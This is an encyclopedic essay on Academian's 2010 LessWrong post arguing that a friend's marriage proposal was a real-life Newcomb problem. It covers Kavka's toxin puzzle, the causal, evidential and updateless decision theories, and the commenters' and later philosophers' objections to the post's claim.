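# "Newcomb's Problem Happened to Me": a marriage proposal as a real-life Newcomb problem

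## The post and the two puzzles behind it

*Newcomb's problem happened to me* is a short post about decision theory, the study of how one ought to choose. The user Academian published it on the community blog LessWrong on 26 March 2010. The post describes a man whose girlfriend would marry him only if he was certain that he would never try to leave her. Academian argues that he faced a real-life version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that usually involves a near-infallible predictor and a million dollars. More broadly, Academian claims that Newcomb's problem and a related case, Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, are more than curiosities and that, like a lot of thought experiments, "they approximately happen".

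The "me" in the title is a joke, which Academian corrects in the first line: "Okay, maybe not me, but someone I know". The decision was a friend's, and Academian retells the friend's account, warning that it may not be accurate. Academian is the mathematician Andrew Critch. In *Deserving Trust / Grokking Newcomb's Problem*, an essay on his website, Critch mentions that he wrote the post on LessWrong six years earlier, and he returns to its theme to argue for keeping faith with people who have trusted you.

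### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle in 1960 but never published it, according to Wolpert and Benford's *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010). The philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. There are two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Before you arrived, a predictor worked out what you would do, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it foresaw that you would take that box alone. Nobody will touch the boxes again until you choose.

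The version that most LessWrong readers know comes from Yudkowsky (2008), in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist whose essays gave the site its start, makes the predictor a superintelligence called Omega that has been right on all 100 occasions so far. (Hence a joke in Academian's post, which introduces the girlfriend as "Omega… er… Kate".) The possible payoffs are these:

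| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | Nothing |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for two-boxing rests on comparing the payoffs within each column. If the million is there, taking both boxes gets you $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it isn't, taking both gets you $1,000 instead of nothing. Either way you are $1,000 better off. One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. Two-boxing strongly dominates one-boxing because it is better in both columns. If the options tied in some columns, the dominance would be weak.

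The argument for one-boxing starts from the predictor's record. Suppose the predictor is right with probability p, whichever way you choose. A one-boxer finds the million with probability p, and so can expect p × $1,000,000 on average. A two-boxer finds it only when the predictor slips up, with probability 1 − p, but collects the visible thousand regardless. One-boxing has the higher expected value when

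p × 1,000,000 > (1 − p) × 1,000,000 + 1,000,

which works out to p > 0.5005. So the predictor need not be anything like a superintelligence. With 99% accuracy, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000. With 60% accuracy the figures are $600,000 and $401,000. Only when the predictor is close to tossing a coin, right no more than 50.05% of the time, does the extra thousand tip the balance the other way.

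That threshold applies only if the predictor is accurate about both one-boxers and two-boxers. Suppose a predictor always guesses "one box" in a town where 90% of people are one-boxers. The predictor is right 90% of the time but fills the opaque box for everyone, so two-boxers get an extra $1,000. The argument for one-boxing works only if one-boxing makes your chance of finding the million more than a tenth of a percentage point higher than two-boxing does, because $1,000 is a tenth of a percent of $1,000,000. When the predictor is another person, we have to estimate both this difference in chances and the ratio of the two prizes, which will rarely be so lopsided in ordinary life.

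Both arguments look sound, but they give opposite advice. Wolpert and Benford trace the conflict to different assumptions about how your choice and the prediction are related, so each side is in effect solving a different game. Yet most people find the answer obvious, and, as Nozick remarked, they split almost evenly over which answer is right.

The split is less even within particular groups. Of the 31 specialists in decision theory who answered the 2009 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, 19 leaned towards two boxes and eight towards one. LessWrong readers favoured one box. In the site's 2012 survey, 61.4% of respondents chose one box and 6.6% chose two, while the rest were unsure, puzzled or gave no answer. That survey came two years after Academian's post, but it gives a fair idea of the audience. Few of these readers needed persuading to take only one box, but that left the question of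 whether anyone would ever face the choice.

### What the decision theories do with the boxes

The disagreement over the boxes has hardened into rival theories of rational choice, and Academian's post presupposes some acquaintance with them.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that you should choose the act whose effects you expect to be best. Since the predictor has already acted, nothing you do now can affect what is in the opaque box. A causal decision theorist therefore assigns some probability q to the box being full and uses the same q for both options. One-boxing is then worth q × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever q is, so the causal decision theorist takes both boxes.

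Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that you should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Learning that you had taken only the opaque box would be very good news, because people who do that are nearly always rich a moment later. Under EDT you let the probability of the million vary with the choice, as in the calculation with p, and the result is one-boxing. The blog post *Poor one-boxers* states that you should take only the opaque box on EDT and both boxes on CDT.

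One-boxers taunt two-boxers with the question "why ain'cha rich?", as Yudkowsky puts it. The best-known answer is from the philosopher James Joyce, whose *Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* Yudkowsky quotes at length. Joyce's two-boxer, Rachel, says that she could never have got the million. The predictor knew her type, so $1,000 was the most she could get, and she got it. She can even admit to wishing she were the type who leaves the $1,000, because she envies the options such people face, not the choice they make. Yudkowsky replies that Rachel could have had the million by choosing differently, because Omega cares only about which boxes you will take, not how you reason. He also finds it odd to call yourself more rational than someone while envying their mere choice.

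Neither of them is likely to convert the other, but both agree that if you have the chance to bind yourself to one-boxing before the predictor examines you, you should take it. Even a causal decision theorist accepts this, because binding yourself at that stage causes the predictor to fill the box. This is usually called precommitment, which means arranging matters now so that you will not, or cannot, choose otherwise later. If CDT goes wrong in Newcomb's problem, it does so only for someone who reaches the boxes without having precommitted. Much of the quarrel over Academian's post is about whether Joe was in that position.

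Updateless decision theory (UDT) makes the binding unnecessary. Under UDT, you follow the policy that would have looked best in advance, even after you learn where you stand. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, a follower of UDT takes one box, just as a follower of EDT does. The two theories differ when both boxes are made of glass, a variant that *Deserving Trust / Grokking Newcomb's Problem* describes in detail. Now you can see whether the million is there before you choose. If it is, taking the extra thousand is no longer bad news, so followers of EDT and CDT both take the two boxes. But a good predictor will have foreseen this and left the large box empty, so people who reason this way don't get to see the million. Followers of UDT choose the policy they would have wanted before the prediction was made, which is to leave the thousand even when they can see the million, so the predictor fills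 the box for them.

Timeless decision theory (TDT), developed by Yudkowsky, is closely related to UDT. Its followers choose as if they were determining the result of a calculation everywhere it is carried out, whether in their own heads or in the predictor's model of them, and they also one-box. The difference between the two theories doesn't matter to Joe's story. In the published post, Joe realises that he must become an "updateless decision agent", while in another version, apparently an earlier draft, he became "a timeless decision theorist". The comments under the post use both names.

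### The toxin puzzle

*Kavka's toxin puzzle* (Somers, 2010) reproduces Kavka's case, which appeared in the journal *Analysis* in January 1983. An eccentric billionaire shows you a vial of toxin. If you drink it, you will be painfully ill for a day, but it won't threaten your life or do lasting harm. The billionaire will pay you a million dollars in the morning if, at midnight, you intend to drink the toxin the following afternoon. You don't have to drink it to get the money, which would be in your account hours before the time for drinking, and you are free to change your mind once you have it.

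The million is harder to win than it sounds, even though most people would put up with a day's illness for that sum and you don't have to drink the toxin to get it. By tomorrow afternoon the bank will have paid the money in or not, so drinking could only make you sick. You will have a good reason not to drink and no reason to drink, and if you are sensible you won't. You know this tonight, and it is very hard, perhaps impossible, to intend to do something while fully expecting that you won't do it. Saying the words or picturing yourself lifting the vial doesn't count as intending to drink. Kavka also rules out the obvious loopholes, such as setting up an outside penalty for failing to drink or hiring a hypnotist to plant the intention in you.

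The million dollars is offered for intending to drink, but wanting the money doesn't give you that intention. You have excellent reasons to form the intention, but they aren't reasons to drink, and intending to do something seems to require reasons to do it. Someone who really followed UDT would avoid this difficulty. They would drink in the afternoon, despite the illness, because drinking was part of the policy that looked best at midnight. They could therefore intend to drink without deceiving themselves.

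The toxin puzzle resembles Newcomb's problem in that someone rewards you early for what you are disposed to do later, and when the time comes, acting on that disposition gains you nothing more. The resemblance is closest when the boxes are glass and you can see that the reward is already yours. A commenter on *Newcomb's problem happened to me* observed that this variant is like the toxin puzzle without the vagueness about what counts as an intention. The puzzles differ in that the midnight intention causes the payment, so a causal decision theorist has no objection to forming it but is unable to, whereas a two-boxer in Newcomb's problem is able to leave the thousand behind but sees no point in it. Academian concedes in a footnote that for anyone who cares about causal reasoning, Joe's predicament is more like Kavka's case than Newcomb's, but calls the distinction "instrumentally irrelevant"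 because the same change in how Joe makes decisions would help him either way. Several readers thought the distinction was very relevant.

### Why Academian wrote it

An argument on LessWrong prompted the post. Academian complains that people still treated these puzzles as "merely abstract linguistic issues", links to a comment thread as evidence, and asks readers not to vote the comments down because they are a valuable record. This view was familiar on the site, where some readers held that Newcomb's problem seems deep because of a trick of wording. In the story, your choice determines whether the money is there, but you aren't allowed to call this "causing" it to be there. These readers said that if they were told how the prediction works, they would count the choice as a cause like any other, and then even a causal decision theorist would take one box. In the blog post *Dude, it's like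 you read my mind*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson lists a third camp beside the one-boxers and the two-boxers. He calls its members "the Wittgensteins", after the philosopher who traced many philosophical problems to confusions about language.

The usual reply was to describe how the predictor might work. It might scan your brain, or it might simulate you and watch which boxes the simulation takes. If it uses a simulation, you can't be sure as you stand before the boxes that you aren't the simulation, and your choice may decide whether the money goes in. Aaronson's post is one example of this reply, and it does show that the story can be told without contradiction. AI theorists are interested in the problem for a similar reason. Yudkowsky notes that a machine with access to its own source code can easily precommit, and that a two-boxing machine that expected to meet Omega would rewrite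 itself as a one-boxer.

Academian accepts that examples involving scanners and simulations can show that such problems are coherent and may matter one day, "but not that they are already commonplace". Academian meant the post to fill that gap with a case that had already happened to a real person and involved no technology.

A footnote then makes the claim more modest, saying the story illustrates that "probabilistic Newcomblike scenarios can and do exist". A "Newcomblike" choice is correlated with an outcome by some route other than the choice's own effects, for example because someone has predicted it. Academian adds that the point does not depend on whether you believe Joe. That is right about whether such scenarios can exist, since an invented suitor would serve as well as a real one. But the claim that they do exist depends on Joe's story being true, because the post offers no other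 example. Even a true story would show only that this happened once, not that it is commonplace.

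## Academian's case that Joe faced Newcomb's problem

Joe said he was very much in love with Kate and wanted to marry her. Kate was "somewhat traditional", so he had to not only ask her but also express certainty that he would never try to leave her if they married. *Newcomb's problem happened to me* calls a proposal sincere if the man is certain of this, and insincere if he only says he is.

Joe thought there was a 10% chance that the marriage would make him unhappy, and he believed that he would then necessarily try to leave. A causal decision theorist should expect this of himself. Once he is married and unhappy, Kate has already said yes, and staying can't cause her to have said it, so he would consider only whether he would be better off leaving. Joe could see this while he was still single, so the most he could honestly have told Kate was that he was 90% sure of staying, and she wanted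 more certainty than that.

### The post's numbers

Academian sets out Joe's beliefs roughly like this:

- If Joe proposes sincerely, Kate is "effectively sure" to believe him.
- If he proposes insincerely, there is a 50% chance that she believes him.
- If she believes him, there is an 80% chance that she says yes.
- If she doesn't believe him, she says no, but she won't be upset enough for it to matter much in comparison with marriage.
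- If they marry, there is a 90% chance that Joe is happy, which he values at 125, and a 10% chance that he is unhappy, which he values at −125.

The units are "megautilons", a joking measure of how much someone values an outcome, and staying single counts as zero. The expected values are then:

Marriage: 0.9 × 125 − 0.1 × 125 = 100

Sincere proposal: 0.8 × 100 = 80

Insincere proposal: 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 = 40

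Academian cares about the ranking, not the exact figures. Joe also had moral objections to insincerity, which would lower the 40 further. But none of this made him sincere, because he could conclude that certainty was worth having without becoming certain.

The figure of 40 is a little low because it values the marriage at 100 for both kinds of suitor, even though an insincere Joe would leave if he were unhappy. Academian later values this option to leave at 10% × 125 = 12.5, but doesn't add it to the insincere proposal. If leaving restores Joe to zero, as the 12.5 implies, a marriage he is free to leave is worth 0.9 × 125 = 112.5, and an insincere proposal is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 112.5 = 45.

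Sincerity is still much better, by 80 to 45. The correction matters because without it Joe would have no temptation to be insincere, since insincerity would halve his chance of marrying Kate and gain him nothing. If anything, 45 is too high, because few people come out of a divorce exactly where they started.

### How far the numbers can move

Academian says that the certainties in the story can become 95% and "it all still works the same", because Joe's predicament is one of a whole family of problems with adjustable probabilities. The post gives no general formula, but its assumptions yield one. Let h be the chance that the marriage is happy, s the chance that Kate believes a sincere proposal, and q the chance that she believes an insincere one. A sincere proposal is worth s × 0.8 × 125 × (2h − 1), and an insincere one q × 0.8 × 125 × h. The 0.8 and the 125 cancel, and sincerity wins when

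q/s < 2 − 1/h.

For Joe's h of 0.9, the right-hand side is 8/9. In the post's version, Kate always believes a sincere proposal, so Joe does better by being sincere as long as she sees through more than one in nine insincere proposals. Academian assumes she sees through half of them.

If Kate is equally good at recognising both kinds of proposal, the same condition says how often she has to be right:

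| Chance of a happy marriage (h) | q/s must be below | Kate must be right more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 52.9% of the time |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 57.1% |
| 0.67 | 0.50 | 66.7% |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 75% |

At h = 0.5, the limit on q/s reaches zero. A marriage that Joe can never leave is then worth nothing to him on average, so it wouldn't be sensible for him to promise Kate one, however insightful she is.

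So for the real Joe, Kate needs to be only slightly better than a coin toss, though whether people read each other even that well is a separate question. The philosopher David Lewis had already shown how little accuracy the original puzzle needs in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979). If r is the ratio of the small prize to the large one, the two ways of reasoning about the boxes lead to different choices once the predictor's average reliability exceeds (1 + r)/2, which is 50.05% for $1,000 and $1,000,000. (Lewis would take both boxes however reliable the predictor was.) Joe's small prize is an eighth of his large one, 12.5 against 100, so Lewis's formula gives him a threshold of 56.25%. The true figure is lower because a two-boxer keeps the $1,000 even when the opaque box is empty, whereas an insincere Joe whom Kate turns down has no marriage to leave.

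Critch's later essay, *Deserving Trust / Grokking Newcomb's Problem*, tests the idea with a much worse predictor, which is perfect 10% of the time and random the rest. One-boxing still wins, because 10% of $1,000,000 is far more than $1,000. If Kate were equally accurate and tossed a coin whenever her insight failed, she would believe 55% of sincere proposals and 45% of insincere ones. Sincerity would then be worth 44 and insincerity 40.5, so Joe should still be sincere, though by a small margin.

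Replacing the certainties with 95% weakens Academian's argument far less. If Kate believes a sincere proposal 95% of the time, and says no 95% of the time instead of always when she doesn't believe Joe, then a sincere proposal is worth about 76 and an insincere one about 48. Academian is therefore right about Kate's side of the story.

The case depends more on how much certainty Kate demands from Joe. If she would settle for 95%, Joe, who is 90% sure of being happy, still falls short, but he no longer needs an absolute vow. Provided that he would stay if happy, he only needs a 50% chance of staying if unhappy. If she would settle for 90%, he already qualifies, so there is no problem. Replying to a sceptic in the comments, Academian suggests a case where Kate wants 90% and Joe is only 80% sure of being happy. He would again have to halve his chance of leaving. Academian remarks that "some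 kind of partial deterrent" would do, and that Joe could supply it himself "in the form of emotions". The problem therefore comes in many versions, but it arises only when Kate wants more certainty than Joe's chance of being happy can give her.

### Marriage as the opaque box

Academian rounds Kate's probabilities to 0 and 1 to bring out the likeness to Newcomb's problem. Kate now says yes if Joe proposes sincerely, but says no and breaks up with him forever if he proposes insincerely. If they marry, they still have a 90% chance of a happy marriage. Academian calls this version "essentially isomorphic" to Newcomb's problem, meaning the two have the same structure.

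Marriage is the opaque box, which Joe may or may not get. The option to leave is the transparent one, a small extra that he can see from the start. Proposing sincerely corresponds to taking only the opaque box, and proposing insincerely to reaching for both. The post's payoff table comes to this:

| | Kate accepts | Kate refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere proposal | Joe is married for good | Little changes |
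| Insincere proposal | Joe is married but free to leave | Little changes |

Insincerity is better by 12.5 in the left-hand column, but the two rows tie in the right-hand column because an option to leave a marriage is worthless to someone who never married. So insincerity dominates only weakly, whereas two-boxing is $1,000 better in both columns. Academian says in a footnote that dropping "if they do get married" from Kate's requirement would make the dominance strong, since Joe would then be giving up his freedom to leave her whether or not they married, but Academian preferred to keep to the actual account. The difference matters little because the tempting argument has the same form either way: whatever Kate says, Joe does at least as well by keeping his options open.

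Academian answers that Joe "can't just take both". In Newcomb's problem, some outcomes are impossible by stipulation, so if you try to take both boxes, you find the opaque one empty. In the real-life version, Academian says, the four outcomes in the table "need not be equally likely".

That reply isn't quite right, because a dominance argument doesn't assume that the outcomes are equally likely. If Kate were 99% likely to say no whatever Joe did, he would still lose nothing by keeping the option to leave. The argument fails because the chance of a yes changes from one row to the other. In the post's original numbers, it is 80% for a sincere proposal and 40% for an insincere one, a large enough difference to outweigh the 12.5. With this correction, Academian's point holds, but it doesn't explain why the chance changes. If Kate's answer is simply an effect of how Joe proposes, a causal decision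 theorist wouldn't have used the dominance argument either.

### The footnote on the toxin puzzle

Academian partly concedes this in the footnote that likens Joe's problem to Kavka's toxin puzzle. For Lewis, the essential feature of Newcomb's problem is that nothing you do now has any effect on whether you get the million. The prediction could come before, during or after your choice, provided that your choice doesn't influence it. So Joe's case could still be a Newcomb problem even though Kate answers after he proposes, but only if her answer doesn't depend causally on what he is choosing. The toxin puzzle lacks this independence, and so does Joe's case, since Kate says yes because she finds him certain.

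The comparison also explains why Joe's arithmetic didn't help him. The table lists a sincere proposal as an option Joe could choose, but Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, holds that we can't intend whatever we want, just as we can't believe whatever we want. Although Joe had good reasons to be certain he would stay, he had no reason to stay if he was unhappy.

The mathematician Leonard Wapner (2024) makes a calculation much like Joe's in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle* and runs into the same obstacle. He replaces Kavka's infallible brain scanner with a fallible lie detector, which recognises a true statement 90% of the time and a lie 80% of the time, and prices the day's illness at $100,000. Intending to drink is then worth $800,000, while falsely claiming the intention is worth $200,000. If the illness costs little enough, intending to drink is still worth more even with a detector barely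 better than chance. Yet Wapner concludes that a rational person can't form the intention, for the reason Kavka gave.

David Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) states the difficulty in its most general form. Suppose my crops ripen next week and yours a week later. You will help with my harvest only if you believe I will help with yours, but I am selling my farm and retiring to Florida, so once my crops are in I gain nothing by helping you. You judge sincerity well and I am a poor liar, so I would benefit from giving you a sincere assurance that I will help. But I can't give one if I expect to have sufficient reason to break it. Joe is in the same position, with marriage in place of the harvest, and the problem arises even if Kate is not infallible.

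Gauthier responds by judging whole courses of action. I would benefit most from giving a sincere assurance and then breaking it, but nobody can choose that course, because giving the assurance sincerely involves intending to keep it. Of the courses I can choose, the best is to give my word and keep it, and this is my reason to help you when the time comes. Gauthier also considers whether this reason might be stronger when I give my word than after you have helped me. This fails too, because if I can foresee that the reason will weaken, I can't give my word sincerely.

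This is close to Academian's reason for setting aside the difference between the two puzzles. The footnote says that Joe would benefit from ways of deciding that are "evidential and time-invariant". If he decided that way, he would take into account that men who would stay are the men Kate accepts, whatever the causal route, and he would judge staying by the same standard after the wedding as before it. Someone who decided like that could propose sincerely and could also decline the $1,000. This seems right as practical advice, but it gives less support to the claim that Joe's problem *was* Newcomb's, and the footnote itself says that the post shows the kinship of the two puzzles "accidentally". The apparently earlier version, in which Joe becomes a "timeless" decision theorist, lacks this footnote, so the concession may well have been an afterthought.

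### What Joe did

In Academian's account, Joe noticed that his situation resembled Newcomb's problem and realised that he had to become an updateless agent. Since he was 90% confident that the marriage would be happy, he made "a moral pre-commitment" never to leave Kate if they married. He then proposed sincerely.

The billionaire's contract in Kavka's puzzle forbids outside incentives, but Kavka notes that a promise to yourself could help if you were "one of those strange people" who never release themselves from one. Joe set out to become that sort of person, though keeping his commitment could leave him worse off overall, unlike Kavka's drinker or Gauthier's farmer. The drinker ends up with a day's illness and a million dollars, and the farmer who returns the help is still better off than if he had harvested alone. If Joe's marriage turns out badly and he keeps his commitment, he is left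 at −125, far worse off than if he had never proposed. Only the odds beforehand justify the commitment. On average it lowers the value of a marriage to him by 12.5, but it raises the value of his proposal from 45 to 80.

When a commenter objected that someone who can precommit isn't facing Newcomb's problem, Academian agreed that the case was "more Newcomblike before Joe realized his ability to pre-commit".

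## The case that Joe's problem was about promises

That concession didn't satisfy everyone. Several readers of *Newcomb's problem happened to me* thought Joe had never faced Newcomb's problem at all. The commenter taw made the case by writing out who moves when. If Kate can see whether Joe has committed himself, and he can't undo it, the order is:

1. Joe commits himself or doesn't.
2. Kate, knowing which, accepts or refuses.
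3. Joe, if he is still free to, leaves or stays.

You solve a game like this by working backward from the last move. Without a commitment to stay, Joe would leave if he were unhappy, so Kate would refuse him. She would accept him if he committed, so he does. If Kate can't see the commitment, or Joe can go back on it, it doesn't affect her answer. She expects him to leave if things go badly, and says no.

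In taw's most complicated version, chance determines whether Kate correctly works out what Joe did, whether the marriage is happy and whether Joe changes his mind. This version is the closest to the post, and Joe solves it by comparing averages, 80 for sincerity against 45 for insincerity. "None of these is remotely Newcombish," taw concluded, arguing that a Newcomb paradox requires a causal loop, which these games lack.

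Another commenter objected that Newcomb's problem requires only reliable prediction. Someone insisted that reliable prediction *is* a causal loop, and the reply was that you can predict a calculator will show 4 for 2 + 2 without any loop. That is right about Newcomb's problem, but it doesn't make Joe's a Newcomb problem. Kate bases her forecast of what he will do partly on a commitment he has already made, so he can improve the forecast by ordinary means.

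### The price of a promise

One commenter called the story "a problem of how much his promises mean". If Joe would mind breaking his word so much that he would stay, he can't enjoy both the marriage and the option to leave, because leaving would do him more harm than good. If he wouldn't mind that much, he can't propose sincerely.

In the post's numbers, leaving takes an unhappy Joe from −125 to zero, so he keeps his promise only if breaking it carries a penalty of more than 125. A causal decision theorist with a conscience that strong would stay, without needing a new decision theory. In the same way, a two-boxer who would feel $1,001 worth of guilt about taking the second box would leave it, and the case would pose no puzzle for decision theory. Academian replied that creating internal deterrents is "a kind of self modification", and agreed that it removes or alters a person's options.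 But if Joe altered his payoffs, he didn't also need to become an updateless agent.

Another reader compared Joe's problem to the paradox of hedonism, the observation that people who aim only at their own happiness often end up with less of it. Joe, similarly, does better if he can be trusted to keep a commitment even when he would gain by breaking it. A sceptic answered that this shows only that people are bad at pursuing long-term goals, since someone who calculated perfectly would realise that aiming directly at happiness was a mistake and stop. The reply was that even perfect calculation can find only the best option open to someone who calculates. If God rewarded people who never reason about means and ends, anyone who discovered this through such reasoning would already have lost the reward.

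A further comment applied the point to Joe, who might never have thought about the 10% chance of unhappiness if he were less self-aware, and could then have proposed with complete sincerity. The comparison is good, but it hardly counts against Academian, because the people who do badly in Newcomb's problem also do so because of how they reason.

### Staying as one-boxing

JGWeissman proposed a "sanity check" under which a problem is equivalent to Newcomb's only if EDT, TDT and UDT all recommend the counterpart of one-boxing and CDT recommends the counterpart of two-boxing. Joe's case fails this check if committing to Kate corresponds to one-boxing, because a causal decision theorist who could commit would also do so.

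A defender of the post suggested matching the choices differently, so that staying when unhappy would be one-boxing and leaving would be two-boxing. Joe's story would then resemble the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. In both cases you act only after learning that you have won, and you don't win if you are someone who would then take the extra. JGWeissman pointed out that this matching also fails the check, because EDT takes both transparent boxes. But that means the transparent-box version itself fails the check too. Failing the check shows that Joe's case isn't the standard problem, but it doesn't show that the two are unrelated.

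Another critic thought the defender was "entering the scenario too early", as if Omega had announced the game a year ahead. Joe has time to bind himself, whereas the person in front of the boxes learns of the game only after the prediction. The critic added that once Joe is married, it would make no sense for him to refuse a divorce just because Kate would have turned down a man who might want one. The defender conceded that "the similarity is somewhat distant."

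The post still had a score of +27, and one critic asked why people were voting up something that had been refuted. The critic argued that no article should score above +5 unless its main point was correct, because readers who skipped the comments would be misled, and people would forget the better reasons for studying the problem once a bad example was refuted. One person who had voted for the post agreed that its claim had failed but still found the article and discussion useful. That voter would have withdrawn the vote only if Academian had defended the claim belligerently.

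The commenter pjeby said the answer depended on which features of the problem you considered most "Newcomb like". To pjeby, the two decisions felt alike even if the mathematics differed. That is a weak criterion, since many decisions feel alike, but pjeby was right that you can't settle the dispute without defining a Newcomb problem.

### Bermúdez's five conditions

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez gives a definition in the opening chapter of Ahmed's *Newcomb's Problem* (2018), a collection of essays. There are two options, A and B, and two possible states of the world, S1 and S2. In the original puzzle, A is taking one box, B is taking both, S1 is a full opaque box and S2 an empty one. Bermúdez requires that:

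1. B pays more than A in each state.
2. A in S1 pays more than B in S2.
3. Neither option has any causal influence on which state is the actual one.
4. The probability of each state depends on the choice, so that A is evidence for S1 and B is evidence for S2.
5. EDT recommends A and CDT recommends B.

Not everyone uses the name this way. Gallow complains in a review, *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, that the collection's contributors mean different things by it. Huw Price and Yang Liu, for instance, argue that you should regard your choice as causing the prediction. CDT and EDT would then agree, so what Price and Liu call Newcomb's problem wouldn't meet Bermúdez's conditions. Those conditions still suit this dispute, because the last is close to JGWeissman's check and the others help explain why a case passes or fails it.

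Joe's story contains two decisions, and a small change to it produces a third:

| | CDT | EDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe is about to propose | Be sincere | Be sincere | Be sincere |
| Joe is married and unhappy | Leave | Leave | Stay |
| Kate made up her mind before Joe deliberated | Keep the option to leave | Give it up | Give it up |

When Joe is about to propose, A is sincerity, B is insincerity, and the two states are Kate's possible answers. The second and fourth conditions hold. The first fails only because the options tie if Kate refuses. The third fails because sincerity helps to bring about a yes, and the fifth fails with it. Joe should be sincere on either theory, but he may not be able to, which is the problem Kavka wrote about.

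Once Joe is married and unhappy, his choice can no longer influence Kate's answer, so the third condition holds. The fourth fails, because Joe knows that Kate said yes, and neither staying nor leaving is evidence that she didn't. CDT and EDT therefore both tell him to leave, while a follower of UDT stays, keeping to the policy that was worth 80 before the proposal. Spencer's *Newcomb's Problem*, another review of Ahmed's collection, describes taking only one box when both are transparent as choosing an option you know for certain to be the worst available. An unhappy Joe who stayed would be doing the same, and giving up far more than $1,000.

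To get the standard problem, suppose that Kate had settled her answer by reading Joe's character before he began to deliberate, and that he didn't yet know her answer. Suppose too that 80% of the men who would give up the option to leave get a yes, and 40% of those who would keep it. If q is Joe's probability that Kate has decided on yes, a causal decision theorist compares q × 100 with q × 112.5 and keeps the option, whatever q is. An evidential decision theorist compares 0.8 × 100 = 80 with 0.4 × 112.5 = 45 and gives the option up. Joe's two choices would still tie if Kate refused, but Academian's suggestion of making Joe renounce his freedom whether or not they marry would break the tie. All five conditions would then hold, provided that Joe still learned something new about his character from his choice.

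Nothing in the post suggests that this is what happened. Joe changed himself first, and Kate then responded to the changed man. Academian said the case was more Newcomblike before Joe realised he could precommit, but even then Kate had not yet answered, and her answer depended on what she would find in him. If Joe really couldn't have committed, he couldn't have chosen to propose sincerely. His only remaining decision would have been whether to leave later, and CDT and EDT agree on that. The critics were right by Bermúdez's definition.

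### Critch's later reply

Critch's essay *Deserving Trust / Grokking Newcomb's Problem*, which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith dates to 2017, avoids the complaint about entering too early because it starts after someone has trusted you and you have benefited, when you could let them down without damaging your reputation. Before trusting you, that person had some chance of predicting whether you would deserve it. Critch argues that this puts you in a version of the transparent-box problem with an imperfect predictor.

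Critch gives the example of a predictor that is perfect only 10% of the time and guesses the rest of the time. If it fills the large box with probability r when guessing, one-boxers average $100,000 + r × $900,000 and two-boxers average $1,000 + r × $900,000, so one-boxers are $99,000 better off on average whatever r is. Critch says that in ordinary life, your reason to be loyal to someone who gave you an opportunity grows with the value of the opportunity and with how well they understood you when they gave it.

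Critch says that to be sure of the million in Newcomb's problem, you must be willing to take only the large box even if you see that it is empty. An accurate predictor then can't leave it empty, because you would prove the prediction wrong by taking it anyway. Critch compares this to being trustworthy even towards people who didn't trust you. Joe's situation has no equivalent, because if Kate turns him down, he has no marriage to stay in.

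This arithmetic helps you choose what kind of person to be before the prediction. Someone already looking at the million can accept this reasoning and still ask why they shouldn't take the thousand as well. Critch answers, much as Aaronson did, that they might be the version the predictor is imagining. The part of you that decides can't rule this out on the grounds that you are conscious and an imagined figure isn't. If your rule were "if I'm conscious, take both", an accurate predictor would have to imagine you following exactly that rule.

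For someone who cares only about what the real person takes home, a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the imagined version is enough to justify leaving the $1,000, and Critch puts the chance at 50%. An unhappy Joe would need a higher chance. Staying loses him 125 if the marriage is real and gains him about 100, by leading Kate to say yes, if she is only imagining it. He should therefore stay only if he thinks it more than about 56% likely that he is in her imagination. The chance might be that high. If Kate always pictured the bad marriage before answering, and it came about only one time in ten, imagined unhappy Joes would outnumber real ones by ten to one.

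Carlsmith takes one box too, but he doubts that uncertainty about who you are can rescue CDT. The argument assumes that the imagined you cares about the real you. If each cares only about itself, the imagined you gains nothing by one-boxing because it is about to vanish, and the real you still does better by taking both boxes. Carlsmith also describes two identical computer programs in separate rooms. Each can send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself, and they are bound to make the same choice. Under CDT, each should take the thousand, which he finds crazy, and this would be so even if the programs wore different-coloured hats and knew exactly which was which.

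Carlsmith's other objection, which bears most directly on Kate, is that a predictor might go by your genes or by what similar people have done, in which case you can't be a version of yourself that the predictor is imagining. *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, a reply to Carlsmith, attributes the connection between your choice and the prediction to your decision algorithm, a much smaller part of you that a predictor can run without modeling you in full. This might apply if Kate put herself in Joe's place and reasoned as he would, but not if she noticed that he had always kept his promises, because his track record was complete before he faced the choice.

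### Binding yourself in advance

If Critch's argument fails, Joe has to rely on the commitment he made beforehand. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, regards binding yourself as uncontroversial when you know the game is coming. But he thinks it turns your future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without deciding anything. A rational person might therefore end up one-boxing but couldn't rationally *decide* to. On this view, if Joe had bound himself and then stayed in a bad marriage, his staying would not be evidence that it was the rational choice.

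Schwarz is more doubtful about binding yourself to one-box in case you ever meet a predictor. In a scenario he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts a million dollars in the opaque box only if you are the sort of person who would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes here, but committed one-boxers get $1,000 and committed two-boxers get $1,001,000. A comment under Schwarz's post objects that people constantly reward trustworthiness, while demons of this kind are rare. Joe knew what Kate wanted, so a vow to her was an uncontroversial way to bind himself. Becoming an updateless agent, as Academian says Joe did, would have exposed him to the demon.

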